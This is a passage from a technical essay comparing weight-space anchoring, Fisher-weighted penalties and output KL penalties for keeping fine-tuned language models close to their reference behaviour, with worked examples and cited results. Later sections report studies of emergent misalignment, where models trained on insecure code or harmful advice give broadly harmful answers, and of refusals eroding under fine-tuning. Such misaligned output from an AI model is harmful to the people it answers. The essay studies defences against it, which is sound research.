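The gradient of the penalty is α(θ − θ0), which takes about three arithmetic operations per weight to compute at each training step, regardless of batch size. For ResNet-101, Li and colleagues put the extra computation at under 1% of a training step. An output KL penalty normally needs a forward pass through the reference model, which takes roughly two operations per weight for every token, or about 200,000 per weight for a batch of 100,000 tokens. This adds around a third to the computation in an ordinary training step on the same tokens.

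A uniform penalty has less of an advantage in memory. It needs a copy of the reference weights, which takes up about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each. An output KL penalty needs the same copy, unless someone has computed and stored the reference outputs beforehand. A diagonal Fisher penalty needs the copy plus one more number per weight.

Nor does anyone have to choose inputs for a uniform penalty, as they must for output KL or the Fisher matrix. The best candidates, the pretraining data, are often unavailable. A penalty on weights pulls just as hard whatever the current batch contains. For a small update it also limits the change on inputs that nobody thought to test. If F_x is the Fisher matrix for a single input x, and μ_x is its largest eigenvalue, then

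½ δᵀF_xδ ≤ ½ μ_x ‖δ‖²

In the earlier model with two weights, μ is about 25, so an update of length 0.1 has a quadratic KL of at most about 0.125. A low KL on one set of inputs gives no comparable limit for other inputs. But μ_x may be very large in a real network, which would make the limit from weight distance too loose to be much use.

There is also an argument from ignorance. Suppose we know that some directions affect the outputs far more than others, but have no idea which. If we average F over all possible orientations, the result is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the expected KL is

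(tr F / 2d) · ‖δ‖²

where tr F is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is the number of weights. On this view the uniform penalty is the Fisher-weighted penalty for someone who knows nothing about the directions. The argument depends on how we write the weights, since rescaling them changes which orientations count as equally likely. It also loses its force once someone can estimate F.

### Target tasks far from the pretraining data

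The Gaussian prior assumes that good weights for the new task lie near the old ones, which is less plausible when the tasks differ a lot. Plested, Shen and Gedeon (2021), in *Rethinking binary hyperparameters for deep transfer learning for image classification*, fine-tuned Inception v4, another convolutional network, from ImageNet to four smaller datasets. They chose Caltech 256 because it was the most like ImageNet, and chose datasets of car models, aircraft models and textures as harder cases. They also trained the network from random weights and, separately, trained only a classifier on frozen pretrained features. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

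| Target dataset | From random weights | Frozen pretrained features | Fine-tuned, weight decay | Fine-tuned, L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech 256 | 67.2 | 83.4 | 83.69 | 84.52 |
| Stanford Cars | 92.7 | 64.2 | 94.59 | 94.42 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 88.8 | 59.9 | 93.78 | 93.29 |
| Describable Textures | 66.8 | 74.6 | 77.30 | 78.32 |

L2-SP did slightly worse than weight decay on cars and clearly worse on aircraft. Plested and colleagues describe it as worse on all three harder datasets, but their table shows an improvement on textures. Frozen features beat training from random weights on Caltech 256 and textures, the two datasets where L2-SP helped, and did much worse on cars and aircraft, where it hurt. The best learning rates were also about ten times higher for cars and aircraft, which suggests that good weights for those tasks lie further from the start. Four datasets are too few to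 be sure, but whether L2-SP helps may depend on how useful the old features are for the new task, which is not always obvious from how similar the images look.

A weaker penalty usually did better on the harder datasets. The best α was 0.0001 for all three, compared with 0.01 for Caltech 256. Plested and colleagues also tried penalising distance from the reference weights only in the lower layers, whose features tend to be more general, and decaying the upper layers toward zero. This reached 94.57% on cars and 93.86% on aircraft, about the same as weight decay.

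These experiments measure accuracy only on the new task. They are evidence against using L2-SP to learn distant tasks, but a developer who wants to preserve old abilities might accept losing half a point of accuracy on aircraft.

### Weight anchoring in language models

Moving the method to language models raises a question of strength. Most of them train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam rescales its pull as well, and the pull is no longer uniform. Applying it as a separate step avoids this:

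θ ← θ − ηα(θ − θ0)

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.00001 and α = 0.1, each step removes a millionth of the distance from the reference, and 1,000 steps remove about 0.1%. The weighted average in the shrinkage formula describes where training would eventually settle, so a short run with a small learning rate needs a much larger α to get anywhere near it.

The most favourable recent evidence comes from evolution strategies, a way to train without computing gradients. The algorithm scores many copies of the model, each with random noise added to its weights, and moves the weights toward the copies that scored well. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that evolution strategies moved the weights about 1,000 times further than GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and seriously damaged earlier skills. *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM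 Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, 2026) proposed a remedy, Anchored Weight Decay, which pulls the weights uniformly back toward the original model after each update.

*LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026), published by the authors' company, Cognizant, reports that average accuracy on earlier tasks fell by about 5 percentage points with 30 noisy copies per step. The anchor reduced this loss to nearly zero without hurting the new task. Using 256 copies had a similar effect but took far more computation. The anchor added 1 to 2% to the running time, with the reference weights held in ordinary memory and copied to the GPU one layer at a time.

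Cognizant attributes the forgetting to a random walk in directions that barely affect the new task's score. These are the flat directions of the shrinkage formula, where a uniform pull is most effective. In a pure random walk, the variance of a weight after 1,000 steps is 1,000 times that of a single step. If each step also removes 1% of the distance from the start, the variance levels off at about 50 times that of a single step. Gradient-based training adds less of this noise, so it may not get the full benefit. The penalty worked, but the length of the update was a poor guide to how much behaviour had changed, since the weights still ended up considerably further from the reference than under GRPO while output KL on the earlier tasks was about the same.

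Other current methods use the same idea selectively or indirectly. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) includes Selective Projection Decay, which pulls a block of weights toward its pretrained values only when a gradient test indicates that the update is heading toward higher loss. The paper also covers low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix and adds a small learned correction BA, where A and B are thin matrices. Ordinary weight decay on A and B then pulls the model toward its reference without requiring a second copy of the weights. But the paper cites earlier work in which LoRA forgot less only to the extent that it also learned less.

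Results for gradient-based fine-tuning are less encouraging. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa, an early language model, to show less bias, for example by flagging fewer harmless sentences as hate speech because they mention Muslims. They then fine-tuned it on new datasets to see whether the improvement lasted. Across three transfers, L2-SP did worse than plain fine-tuning on six of seven measures of bias, though most of the gaps were smaller than the usual spread between runs.

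Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a mix of 8,000 facts it did not know and 8,000 it did, and tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. With plain fine-tuning, accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93% early in training and ended at 78%. The weight-space methods they tried, including an L2 penalty toward an earlier snapshot, all finished between 78% and 84%. A penalty on output KL kept accuracy at 91%, while the model learned the new facts about as well.

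They trace the forgetting to overlap between new and old facts. Teaching the model about invented places with realistic names damaged its knowledge of real cities, but using random identifiers instead of the names caused almost no forgetting. This fits the shrinkage formula. If new and old facts depend on the same weight directions, the new task's loss curves sharply along them, and a uniform penalty weak enough to let the model learn the new facts will also let the weights move in those directions.

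## The case for weighting the distance by the Fisher matrix

Supporters of a Fisher-weighted penalty agree that anchoring the weights is a reasonable way to preserve behaviour. They object that the uniform penalty penalises moves of the same size equally in every direction, even though some directions change the outputs far more than others.

The two-weight model shows how much this can matter. Its log-odds are 10a + 0.1b, and at the reference, where both weights are zero, the diagonal entries of F are 25 and 0.0025. Suppose a new task has the loss ½(a − 1)² + ½(b − 1)², which is lowest when both weights are 1. With the penalty ½(25a² + 0.0025b²), training settles at a = 0.038 and b = 0.998. The task loss falls from 1 to 0.46, and the old log-odds change by only 0.48. A uniform penalty with an α of about 20 limits the change in log-odds to the same 0.48, but it holds both weights at 0.048,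 and the task loss falls only to 0.91.

The whole advantage comes from b, which training on the new task can change with almost no effect on the old outputs. If the new task depended on a alone, the two penalties would offer the same trade-off. The case for weighting therefore assumes that a large network can learn much of a new task by moving its weights in directions that hardly affect its old behaviour. Kaplan and colleagues found that learning new facts damages knowledge of similar old ones, which suggests that this isn't always possible.

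### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known Fisher-weighted penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They derived it from Bayes' rule. Let D_A be the old data and D_B the new. If the two datasets are independent given the weights, then

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) + constant

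The first term on the right is minus the new task loss. The second contains everything the old data can contribute, so anyone who could store p(θ | D_A) could delete the old data. For a neural network this distribution is far too complicated to store. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature at the peak. If θ0 is the peak, the gradient there is zero, and

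−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ constant + ½ δᵀ(N·F + P)δ

Here N is the number of old examples, and P is the precision (inverse variance) of whatever prior we placed on the weights before seeing any data. Strictly, the curvature of the old loss is its Hessian, but N·F is close to this when the model fits the old data well. EWC drops P, keeps only the diagonal of F and replaces N with a constant λ to be tuned:

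L(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_j F_jj (θ_j − θ0_j)²

The procedure has four steps.

1. Train on the old task, or take an existing model, and save its weights θ0.
2. Take a sample of old inputs. For each one, draw an output from the model, compute the gradient of its log-probability and square every entry. The averages of these squares are the F_jj.
3. Train on the new task with the penalty added. The penalty's gradient for weight j is λF_jj(θ_j − θ0_j), so it acts like a spring with stiffness λF_jj.
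4. Before any further task, repeat step 2 at the latest weights and add another penalty centred on them. With a single fixed reference, this step is unnecessary.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with its own fixed shuffle of the image pixels. Plain gradient descent forgot the earlier tasks. A uniform penalty protected the first task but kept the network from learning later ones well, whereas EWC protected the first task and still learned the later ones well. These tasks favour weighting the penalty, because a network with spare capacity can handle each shuffle with partly separate weights.

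EWC's penalty is the quadratic form already derived from output KL, except that it keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. The Bayesian argument for it requires θ0 to be at a peak of the old posterior, which is doubtful for a language model whose developers stopped training long before it converged. The KL derivation doesn't need this assumption because KL to the reference is zero at θ0 and has zero gradient there, however good or bad the reference is.

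In the Bayesian argument, λ is the number of old examples, N, that the penalty stands in for. If the new loss is averaged over n examples instead of summed, λ becomes N/n, which is 50 for 100,000 old examples and 2,000 new ones. For a model pretrained on trillions of tokens, this rule would make λ so large that the weights could hardly move in any direction that affects the model's output, so in practice people tune λ.

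### Approximating a matrix that is too large to store

A model with 7 billion weights has a Fisher matrix with 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would take up about 100 million terabytes at 16 bits per entry. The diagonal takes up 14 gigabytes and, like the full matrix, gives the same penalty when we rescale individual weights.

What the diagonal loses is the interaction between weights. The two-weight model has already shown that it penalises changes that cancel: for δ = (0.01, −1), KL is zero, but the diagonal form gives

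½(25 · 0.01² + 0.0025 · 1²) = 0.0025

For δ = (0.01, 1) the log-odds rise by 0.2, and the full form gives 0.005. The diagonal form gives 0.0025 again, because squaring each change separately discards its sign. This is half the full form's value, whereas for the previous update the diagonal form was too high.

The second error grows with the number of weights. If k weights have equal effects and all push an output the same way, the full form is k times the diagonal one. If their signs are random, the cross terms cancel on average and the diagonal is about right. But gradient descent moves many weights together to produce one change in the output, so the signs aren't random and the diagonal probably underestimates the KL of many real updates. Tuning λ can correct only a constant error, and this one depends on the direction of the update.

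A Kronecker-factored approximation keeps many of the interactions within a layer. Consider a layer that multiplies its incoming activations h by a weight matrix, and let g be the gradient of an output's log-probability with respect to the layer's result. To first order, an update Δ to the matrix changes that log-probability by gᵀΔh. The approximation treats h and g as independent when averaging the square of this change, which gives the penalty

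½ tr(C_g Δ C_h Δᵀ), with C_h = E[hhᵀ] and C_g = E[ggᵀ]

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full Fisher block has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. C_h and C_g together have about 34 million, twice the number of weights in the layer. The usual version of this approximation ignores interactions between layers.

A low-rank approximation keeps only the m eigenvectors u_i of F with the largest eigenvalues μ_i, and uses the penalty ½ Σ_i μ_i(u_iᵀδ)². Updates orthogonal to these eigenvectors go unpenalised, which is safe only if the discarded eigenvalues are small in total as well as individually. In the two-weight model, F has a single nonzero eigenvalue, so m = 1 is exact. The Kronecker form is also exact there, because the model behaves like a layer with one fixed input. Both therefore give 0 and 0.005 for the two updates that the diagonal approximation penalises equally.

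One can also compute ½δᵀFδ without storing F. Automatic differentiation can give the first-order change in the logits, Jδ, for a batch of inputs, and half the variance of that change is the quadratic form. This takes at least as much computation per token as running the reference model and requires inputs throughout training, so one could just as well penalise output KL directly. The advantage of a stored Fisher approximation is that one can compute it once and then delete the inputs, which matters if the old data are private or belong to someone else.

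### Sampled outputs and dataset labels

Many implementations of EWC use dataset labels in step 2 instead of sampled outputs, which gives a matrix called the empirical Fisher. This matrix generally does not converge to F as the dataset grows, so despite its name it is not just a finite-sample estimate of F.

If a model uses a single logit to give an outcome probability 0.9, the true Fisher information for that logit is 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.1 when the outcome occurs and −0.9 when it does not. The empirical Fisher is therefore 0.1² = 0.01, a ninth of the true value, if the outcome occurs in every training example, and (−0.9)² = 0.81, nine times the true value, if it never occurs.

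These errors are unhelpful for anchoring because the empirical Fisher gives less weight to answers that the model gets right with confidence and more to the ones it gets wrong, although the right answers are usually the ones worth preserving. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, by Kunstner and colleagues, argues that the empirical Fisher does not in general capture second-order information. Saving computation is a weak reason to use it, since drawing an output from the model takes little extra work and both versions then need one backward pass per example.

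Another shortcut is to average the gradients over a batch before squaring them. With sampled outputs, the gradients average to zero, so a batch of 64 makes every entry about 64 times too small, which increasing λ can correct. With dataset labels, the average gradient is usually not zero, and the shortcut also changes the entries' relative sizes. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared several common implementations of EWC and concluded that many published results could probably be improved by computing the Fisher differently. A poor result for the Fisher penalty may therefore come from a poor estimate of the matrix.

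### Editing facts in a language model

A recent test of weighting comes from knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in a model by modifying its weights directly. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) first examined an earlier method, AlphaEdit, which projects each update away from activation directions associated with existing knowledge. They found that the projection was close to the identity matrix at its default setting, and that switching it off made little difference over most of the range they tried. Most of the protection for existing knowledge came from AlphaEdit's uniform penalty on the size of the update.

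Their own method, also called FisherEdit, replaces that penalty with a weighted one. For an update Δ to a weight matrix, it minimises

‖ΔK₁ − E‖² + ‖ΔK_p‖² + λ Σ_ij F_ij Δ_ij²

K₁ holds the activations produced by the prompts for the new facts, and E is the change in the layer's output that those facts require. K_p holds the activations for earlier edits, so the middle term keeps new edits from undoing old ones. Because the expression is quadratic, each row of Δ can be solved for exactly, without gradient descent.

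Yang and colleagues derive the weighted term by expanding output KL to second order. They then make two further approximations by keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix and using the empirical Fisher, which they compute from 1,000 examples in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. They process each example separately, which avoids the batching error. The penalty measures distance from the weights just before each batch of 100 edits, so over a long series of edits it limits the change in each batch but not the total distance from the original model.

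They made about 1,000 edits to each of three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Efficacy is the percentage of edits for which the model prefers the new answer to the old one, and generalisation is the same percentage for paraphrased prompts. Specificity is the percentage of prompts about neighbouring facts for which the model still prefers the correct answer. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on the CounterFact benchmark.

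| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FisherEdit | 99.90 | 90.92 | 75.68 |
| FisherEdit, largest 1% of Fisher entries replaced by the median | 99.49 | 90.87 | 74.03 |
| FisherEdit, all but the largest 10% replaced by the median | 99.69 | 91.49 | 74.29 |
| Uniform penalty, λ = 0.001 | 99.90 | 91.02 | 72.22 |
| AlphaEdit, λ = 1 (published setting) | 99.79 | 90.15 | 73.25 |
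| AlphaEdit, λ = 0.001 | 99.90 | 90.77 | 74.95 |

Replacing the uniform penalty with the Fisher diagonal raised specificity by 3.5 points and left the other scores almost unchanged. Flattening the largest 1% of entries in each layer removed about half of this gain. In one layer of Llama 3, those entries held 17% of the diagonal's total. Random penalty weights did worse than uniform ones on all three measures, so uneven weighting alone doesn't explain the improvement.

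The size of the gain is less certain. The uniform run used the same λ as the Fisher run, so the two penalties may have differed in overall strength as well as in their distribution across weights. Yang and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's projection has little effect. If so, AlphaEdit at λ = 0.001 should be almost the same method as the uniform penalty, yet its specificity was 2.7 points higher than the uniform penalty's and only 0.7 points below FisherEdit's. Either the projection matters more at that λ than they suggest, or single runs are noisy.

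There is some evidence of noise. Over three repeats with the edits in shuffled order, FisherEdit's specificity averaged 73.91, against 73.75 for AlphaEdit. FisherEdit did better on generalisation, at 92.68 against 90.17. On the other two models, its average over the three scores was 1.9 and 1.0 points above AlphaEdit's best setting. Weighting seems to help, but by less than the 3.5 points in the ablation.

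The estimate took about 18 minutes to compute, compared with nearly 11 hours for AlphaEdit's preparation. It was also fairly stable. With only 50 examples, the average score was 87.94, compared with 88.66 for 1,000. When Yang and colleagues recomputed the diagonal after all the edits, its rank correlation with the original was 0.86 to 0.90 in each edited layer. Updating it after every batch, using the newly edited facts as inputs, slightly lowered every score. These results don't show whether the diagonal approximates F accurately, because the same omissions affect every estimate.

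FisherEdit also preserved general ability well. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts each token, rose from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000, a smaller increase than for the competing editing methods. The paper gives only editing scores for the uniform ablation, so it's unclear how much of this came from the weighting.

### Fisher-weighted safety penalties

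*Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to keep a chat model refusing harmful requests while it is fine-tuned on harmless data. Its method, AlignGuard-LoRA, splits the low-rank adaptation update into two parts. One lies along the eigenvectors of a Fisher matrix that have the largest eigenvalues, and has a Fisher-weighted penalty. The remainder is meant for learning the new task, and has a penalty weighted by a separate matrix H. Two further terms discourage overlap between the parts.

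The AlignGuard-LoRA paper tested refusals with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts. The original Llama 3 model refused 91.3% of the harmful prompts. It refused 71.4% after ordinary low-rank fine-tuning on summarisation and 92.3% after fine-tuning with AlignGuard-LoRA. Removing the Fisher-weighted penalty increased the loss of refusals by about 17%, so the other terms evidently account for much of the protection.

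Das and colleagues also compared three choices of H. "Refusal drift" is the loss of refusals, and GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks.

| Weighting of the task part (H) | Refusal drift | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 13.2% | 85.1 |
| Squared gradients | 9.1% | 85.7 |
| Fisher diagonal | 7.4% | 86.3 |

Fisher weighting did better on both measures, which makes it unlikely that it simply held the model back more. But H applies only to the task part of the update. The safety part had a Fisher-weighted penalty in all three cases, so the table does not compare a uniform safety anchor with a Fisher-weighted one.

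The matrix is also not clearly the output Fisher for refusals. The main text defines F as the average outer product of gradients of the new task's loss. Such a matrix gives the most weight to directions that affect the new task, and protects refusals only if they depend on the same directions. An appendix instead describes gradients over "alignment-sensitive tokens". Das and colleagues check the connection by moving the model along individual eigenvectors, and report that larger eigenvalues went with larger drops in refusals. This is a sensible test that any method using a proxy for F could include.

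There are other reasons to treat the results with some caution. The 92.3% refusal rate is higher than the original model's, which is hard to reconcile with the headline claim that the method cuts alignment drift by up to 50%. The paper also gives the size of the model in its forgetting experiments as 13 billion weights in one place and 7 billion in another.

In some work, "Fisher" refers to a different quantity. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, study guard models, which are classifiers that screen requests before they reach another model. They fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 harmless instruction-following examples, and the refusal rate of one, Granite Guardian, on harmful test prompts fell from 85% to zero. They brought it back to 75% by penalising changes in the model's activations along directions that separate harmful prompts from harmless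 ones.

They describe the weights in this penalty as a diagonal approximation to the Fisher information, but the formula is the mean square of the activation along each direction and contains no gradient. To first order, a change v in a layer's activations alters an output's log-probability by gᵀv, so v should be weighted by C_g from the Kronecker form, whereas squared activations belong to C_h. A direction in which activations average 10 but have no effect on the output would get a weight of 100 before normalisation, although its Fisher information is zero.

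The method may still work, since large activations can be important for other reasons. But the test used only 20 harmful prompts, and refusals fell from 17 to 0, then rose to 15. This is some evidence for anchoring activations on safety prompts, but very little for Fisher weighting.

### Choosing the inputs

Because F depends on the chosen inputs, even an exact Fisher matrix can fail to protect behaviour we want to keep. For example, a weight c might have no effect on ordinary text but set the log-odds of refusing a harmful prompt to 2.2 + 10c. At c = 0 the model refuses about 90% of harmful prompts, and the Fisher information for c on those prompts is 100 · 0.09 = 9. If one input in 10,000 is a harmful prompt, the average falls to 0.0009. If none are, the average is zero and training can move c any distance without penalty, whereas a uniform penalty would still discourage the change.

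This concern applies to FisherEdit, which estimates the Fisher diagonal from MMLU. Exam questions rarely call for a refusal, and Das and colleagues took the harmless half of their benchmark mainly from MMLU. A diagonal computed from it would protect refusals only to the extent that they share weights with answering exam questions. Yang and colleagues were trying to preserve factual knowledge and general ability, so this isn't a flaw in their work, but their estimate would be a poor choice for preserving safety training.

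One remedy is to include the right prompts on purpose. F is an average over inputs, so matrices from different sources combine in any proportion we choose:

F = (1 − w) · F_general + w · F_refusal

With w = 0.5, the entry for c in the example is about 4.5. But the safety prompts need to be varied. Hossain and colleagues computed their weights from 38 distinct harmful prompts and 20 factual questions, repeated to fill 80 places. A set that small could easily miss whole kinds of request. Even with good coverage, the penalty gives a low weight to refusals the model makes with near certainty, which is a weakness of the quadratic form itself.

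The usual safeguard for inputs that nobody thought to include is to add a small constant ε to every diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix. This in effect restores the prior precision P that EWC leaves out, adding a weak uniform penalty to the Fisher-weighted one. In the two-weight model, an ε of 0.0025 doubles the penalty on b but raises the penalty on a by only 0.01%. The refusal weight c, whose Fisher entry is zero on ordinary text, would then get the same small penalty that b had before. That may still be too weak to protect the refusals, but with a much larger ε the model could no longer learn freely through insensitive weights.

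## The case for penalising output KL directly

A Fisher-weighted penalty approximates output KL, and most of its difficulties come from the approximation. Supporters of a direct penalty argue that a model's behaviour consists of its outputs, so training should skip the approximation and penalise the difference between the model's outputs and the reference model's.

### Computing the penalty in supervised training

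In supervised fine-tuning, we run the same text through the model being trained and the reference model, and the penalty is the average KL between their next-token distributions. Both models give a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so we can compute each KL exactly, without sampling. Only the model being trained receives gradients.

If the text is the fine-tuning data itself, forward KL amounts to training on softened targets. Let e_y be the vector with 1 at the training token and 0 elsewhere, q the model's probabilities and p the reference's. With respect to the logits, the gradient of the task loss is q − e_y and the gradient of forward KL is q − p. Adding λ times the KL gradient to the task gradient gives

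(1 + λ) · [ q − (e_y + λp)/(1 + λ) ]

Apart from the factor 1 + λ, this is the gradient of ordinary training with (e_y + λp)/(1 + λ) as the target instead of e_y. With λ = 0.1, the target puts about 91% of the probability on the training token and distributes the other 9% according to the reference probabilities. With λ = 1, the split is even. The target barely changes where the reference already gave the training token a high probability, so the penalty mostly affects tokens to which the reference gave a low probability.

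Summing over the vocabulary uses a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, 32-bit logits for 1,000 positions take up 600 megabytes per model. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) penalised reverse KL over the full vocabulary and had to cut the number of examples on each GPU from four to one. Storing the reference's probabilities in advance would avoid the second forward pass, but would take 300 gigabytes for a million tokens at 16 bits per entry.

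Low-rank adaptation saves memory because switching off the adapter turns the model in training back into the reference, so no second copy of the weights is needed. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compute the penalty this way in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* and call its overhead negligible.

### Sampled log-ratios in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the usual estimate of reverse KL is the log-ratio log π − log π0 at the tokens the model has sampled. It is right on average, but individual values vary widely. In their reinforcement learning runs, Elcock and colleagues used a steadier estimator known as k3. With r = π0(y)/π(y) for the sampled token y,

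k3 = r − 1 − log r

Since r averages to 1 when y comes from π, k3 has the same average as the log-ratio, and it is never negative. Suppose the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the reference gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The log-ratio is 0.693 for the first token and −0.405 for the second, while k3 is 0.193 and 0.095. Both average to 0.144, which is the reverse KL.

The log-ratio of a sampled token is correct on average as an estimate of the KL divergence, but differentiating it gives the wrong gradient. With the sampled token held fixed, the derivative of the log-ratio is the score, which averages to zero. Adding the log-ratio to the loss therefore adds noise to the gradient but no average pull toward the reference. The usual solution is to subtract λ times the log-ratio from the reward, so that the reinforcement learning update makes tokens with a high log-ratio less likely.

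Differentiating k3 does pull π toward π0, but it follows the gradient of forward KL. The derivative of k3 is (1 − r)∇log π, and averaging this over tokens sampled from π leaves −Σ_y π0(y)∇log π(y), which is the gradient of KL(π0 || π) in that context. The difference between forward and reverse KL hardly matters for small updates, because both have the same quadratic form.

### What the direct penalty gains

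Penalising output KL directly requires no assumption about the size of the update. In the two-weight model, moving a from 0 to 1 raises the log-odds from 0 to 10. The Fisher-weighted quadratic penalty for this update is 12.5, almost three times the exact forward KL of 4.31. The reverse KL, which levels off for large changes, is only 0.69.

The direct penalty also ignores any change in the weights that leaves the outputs unchanged, whereas the quadratic form can penalise such a change if it is large, even with the exact Fisher matrix. In the earlier ReLU unit, moving the weights from 1 and 1 to 10 and 0.1 left every output the same, so the output KL is zero. But the quadratic form uses the first-order change in the unit's output, which is 9x − 0.9x = 8.1x for a positive input x. The quadratic form is therefore positive if the unit affects the model's predictions at all.

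Finally, penalising output KL directly doesn't require estimating a Fisher matrix, so there is no need to choose between a diagonal and a Kronecker form, or between sampled outputs and dataset labels.

### Only the measured inputs count

The main objection is that a KL penalty constrains the model's outputs only on the inputs where we compute it. The weight c from the earlier example has no effect on ordinary text but sets the log-odds of refusing a harmful prompt to 2.2 + 10c. If c moves from 0 to −0.44, the refusal rate falls from 90% to 10%. The KL on ordinary text is still zero, so a penalty computed there does nothing to prevent the change.

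A uniform weight penalty would pull c back, but its strength would not depend on how much c affects the output. With α = 0.1, moving c to −0.44 adds 0.0097 to the loss, and the same step in a weight that affects no output adds just as much. A penalty strong enough to protect refusals would therefore restrict every other weight too.

The usual reply is to choose which inputs the penalty is computed on. On harmful prompts, the same change in c gives a forward KL of about 1.76 nats. If these prompts make up half of the inputs, the average is 0.88 nats, compared with 0.00018 if they are one in 10,000. Nobody has to write ideal answers to the prompts, since the reference model can generate the responses and supplies the target probabilities. This still doesn't cover the kinds of request that nobody thought to include.

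The objection that a direct KL penalty depends on the chosen inputs applies equally to a Fisher-weighted penalty. If we store a Fisher estimate, we choose those inputs before training. A direct penalty needs inputs throughout training, but we can add new prompts if a problem appears halfway.

The toy example may also exaggerate the problem, because c controls only refusals. In a real network many behaviours share the same weights, so holding outputs steady on one set of inputs may also steady them on others. The size of this effect is an empirical question.

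### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a severe test of a KL penalty because the damage appears far from the training data. A model fine-tuned on narrowly bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, may start giving harmful answers to everyday questions. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four such datasets, containing insecure code or subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They computed KL only on the training examples, then tested the model on general questions and held-out questions from the narrow domain. A language model judged the answers and counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but scored low on alignment.

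The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | General questions: no penalty | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.1 | Narrow domain: no penalty | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 50.2 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 18.4 | 3.0 | 22.7 | 19.6 | 9.2 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 10.3 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 52.5 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 13.8 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 | 6.6 |

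At λ = 0.1, the penalty removed around 90% of the general misalignment, but the model also learned much less of the narrow behaviour. At λ = 0.03, narrow misalignment stayed close to its level without the penalty, yet general misalignment fell by about half for medical and security advice and by 87% for code. So the penalty did more than slow all learning, and it protected outputs on inputs where nobody had measured KL.

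The scores come from single runs, and the paper gives both 2.2% and 3.0% for the legal model on general questions at λ = 0.1, so small differences mean little. The broad pattern also held for a model with 32 billion weights, where λ = 0.1 reduced general misalignment after training on legal, medical or security data from 35–41% to 2.5–6%.

The KL penalty impaired learning on harmless tasks that contradict what the model already knows. Kaczér and colleagues built a set of arithmetic problems in which the operators swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30% to 38% of the problems at the three levels with swapped operators. With the KL penalty, it solved 1% or fewer. The penalty did no harm on similar problems with normal operators.

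A task can be unfamiliar without causing this conflict. Before training, the model could answer none of a set of reading questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. It reached 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% with the penalty. A plausible explanation is that the reference was confidently wrong about swapped operators, but in Faroese it was only unsure and could copy the answers from the text.

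The failure on swapped operators is more complete than we would expect at λ = 0.1. If forward KL were averaged over tokens in the same way as the task loss, the softened target would still give the training token a probability of at least 91%. The effective penalty may have been much stronger, for instance if the code summed KL over tokens but averaged the task loss. We can't compare values of λ from different papers unless we know how each one scales the two losses.

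Reinforcement learning showed a more gradual trade-off. Training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics with no KL penalty raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%. With penalty coefficients of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, accuracy ended at 88%, 78% and 61%, so the strongest penalty left the model less accurate than before training.

The protection may also be short-lived. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), cited by Kaczér and colleagues, found that a KL penalty suppresses the broad misbehaviour, but that a minimal amount of further training without the penalty brings it out. A developer who releases the weights, or allows later fine-tuning without the penalty, could therefore lose the benefit quickly.

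Soligo and colleagues explain this by saying that general misalignment takes a smaller weight update than narrow misalignment and is a more stable solution. If so, a uniform weight penalty could make general misalignment more likely, because it favours the smaller of two updates that fit the same data.

The phenomenon itself also calls for some caution. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but this depended largely on differences in response length. Once the lengths matched, models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. Kaczér and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing runs on identical data with and without a penalty, though the size of the effect could still depend on the dataset's style.

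### Measuring KL on safety prompts

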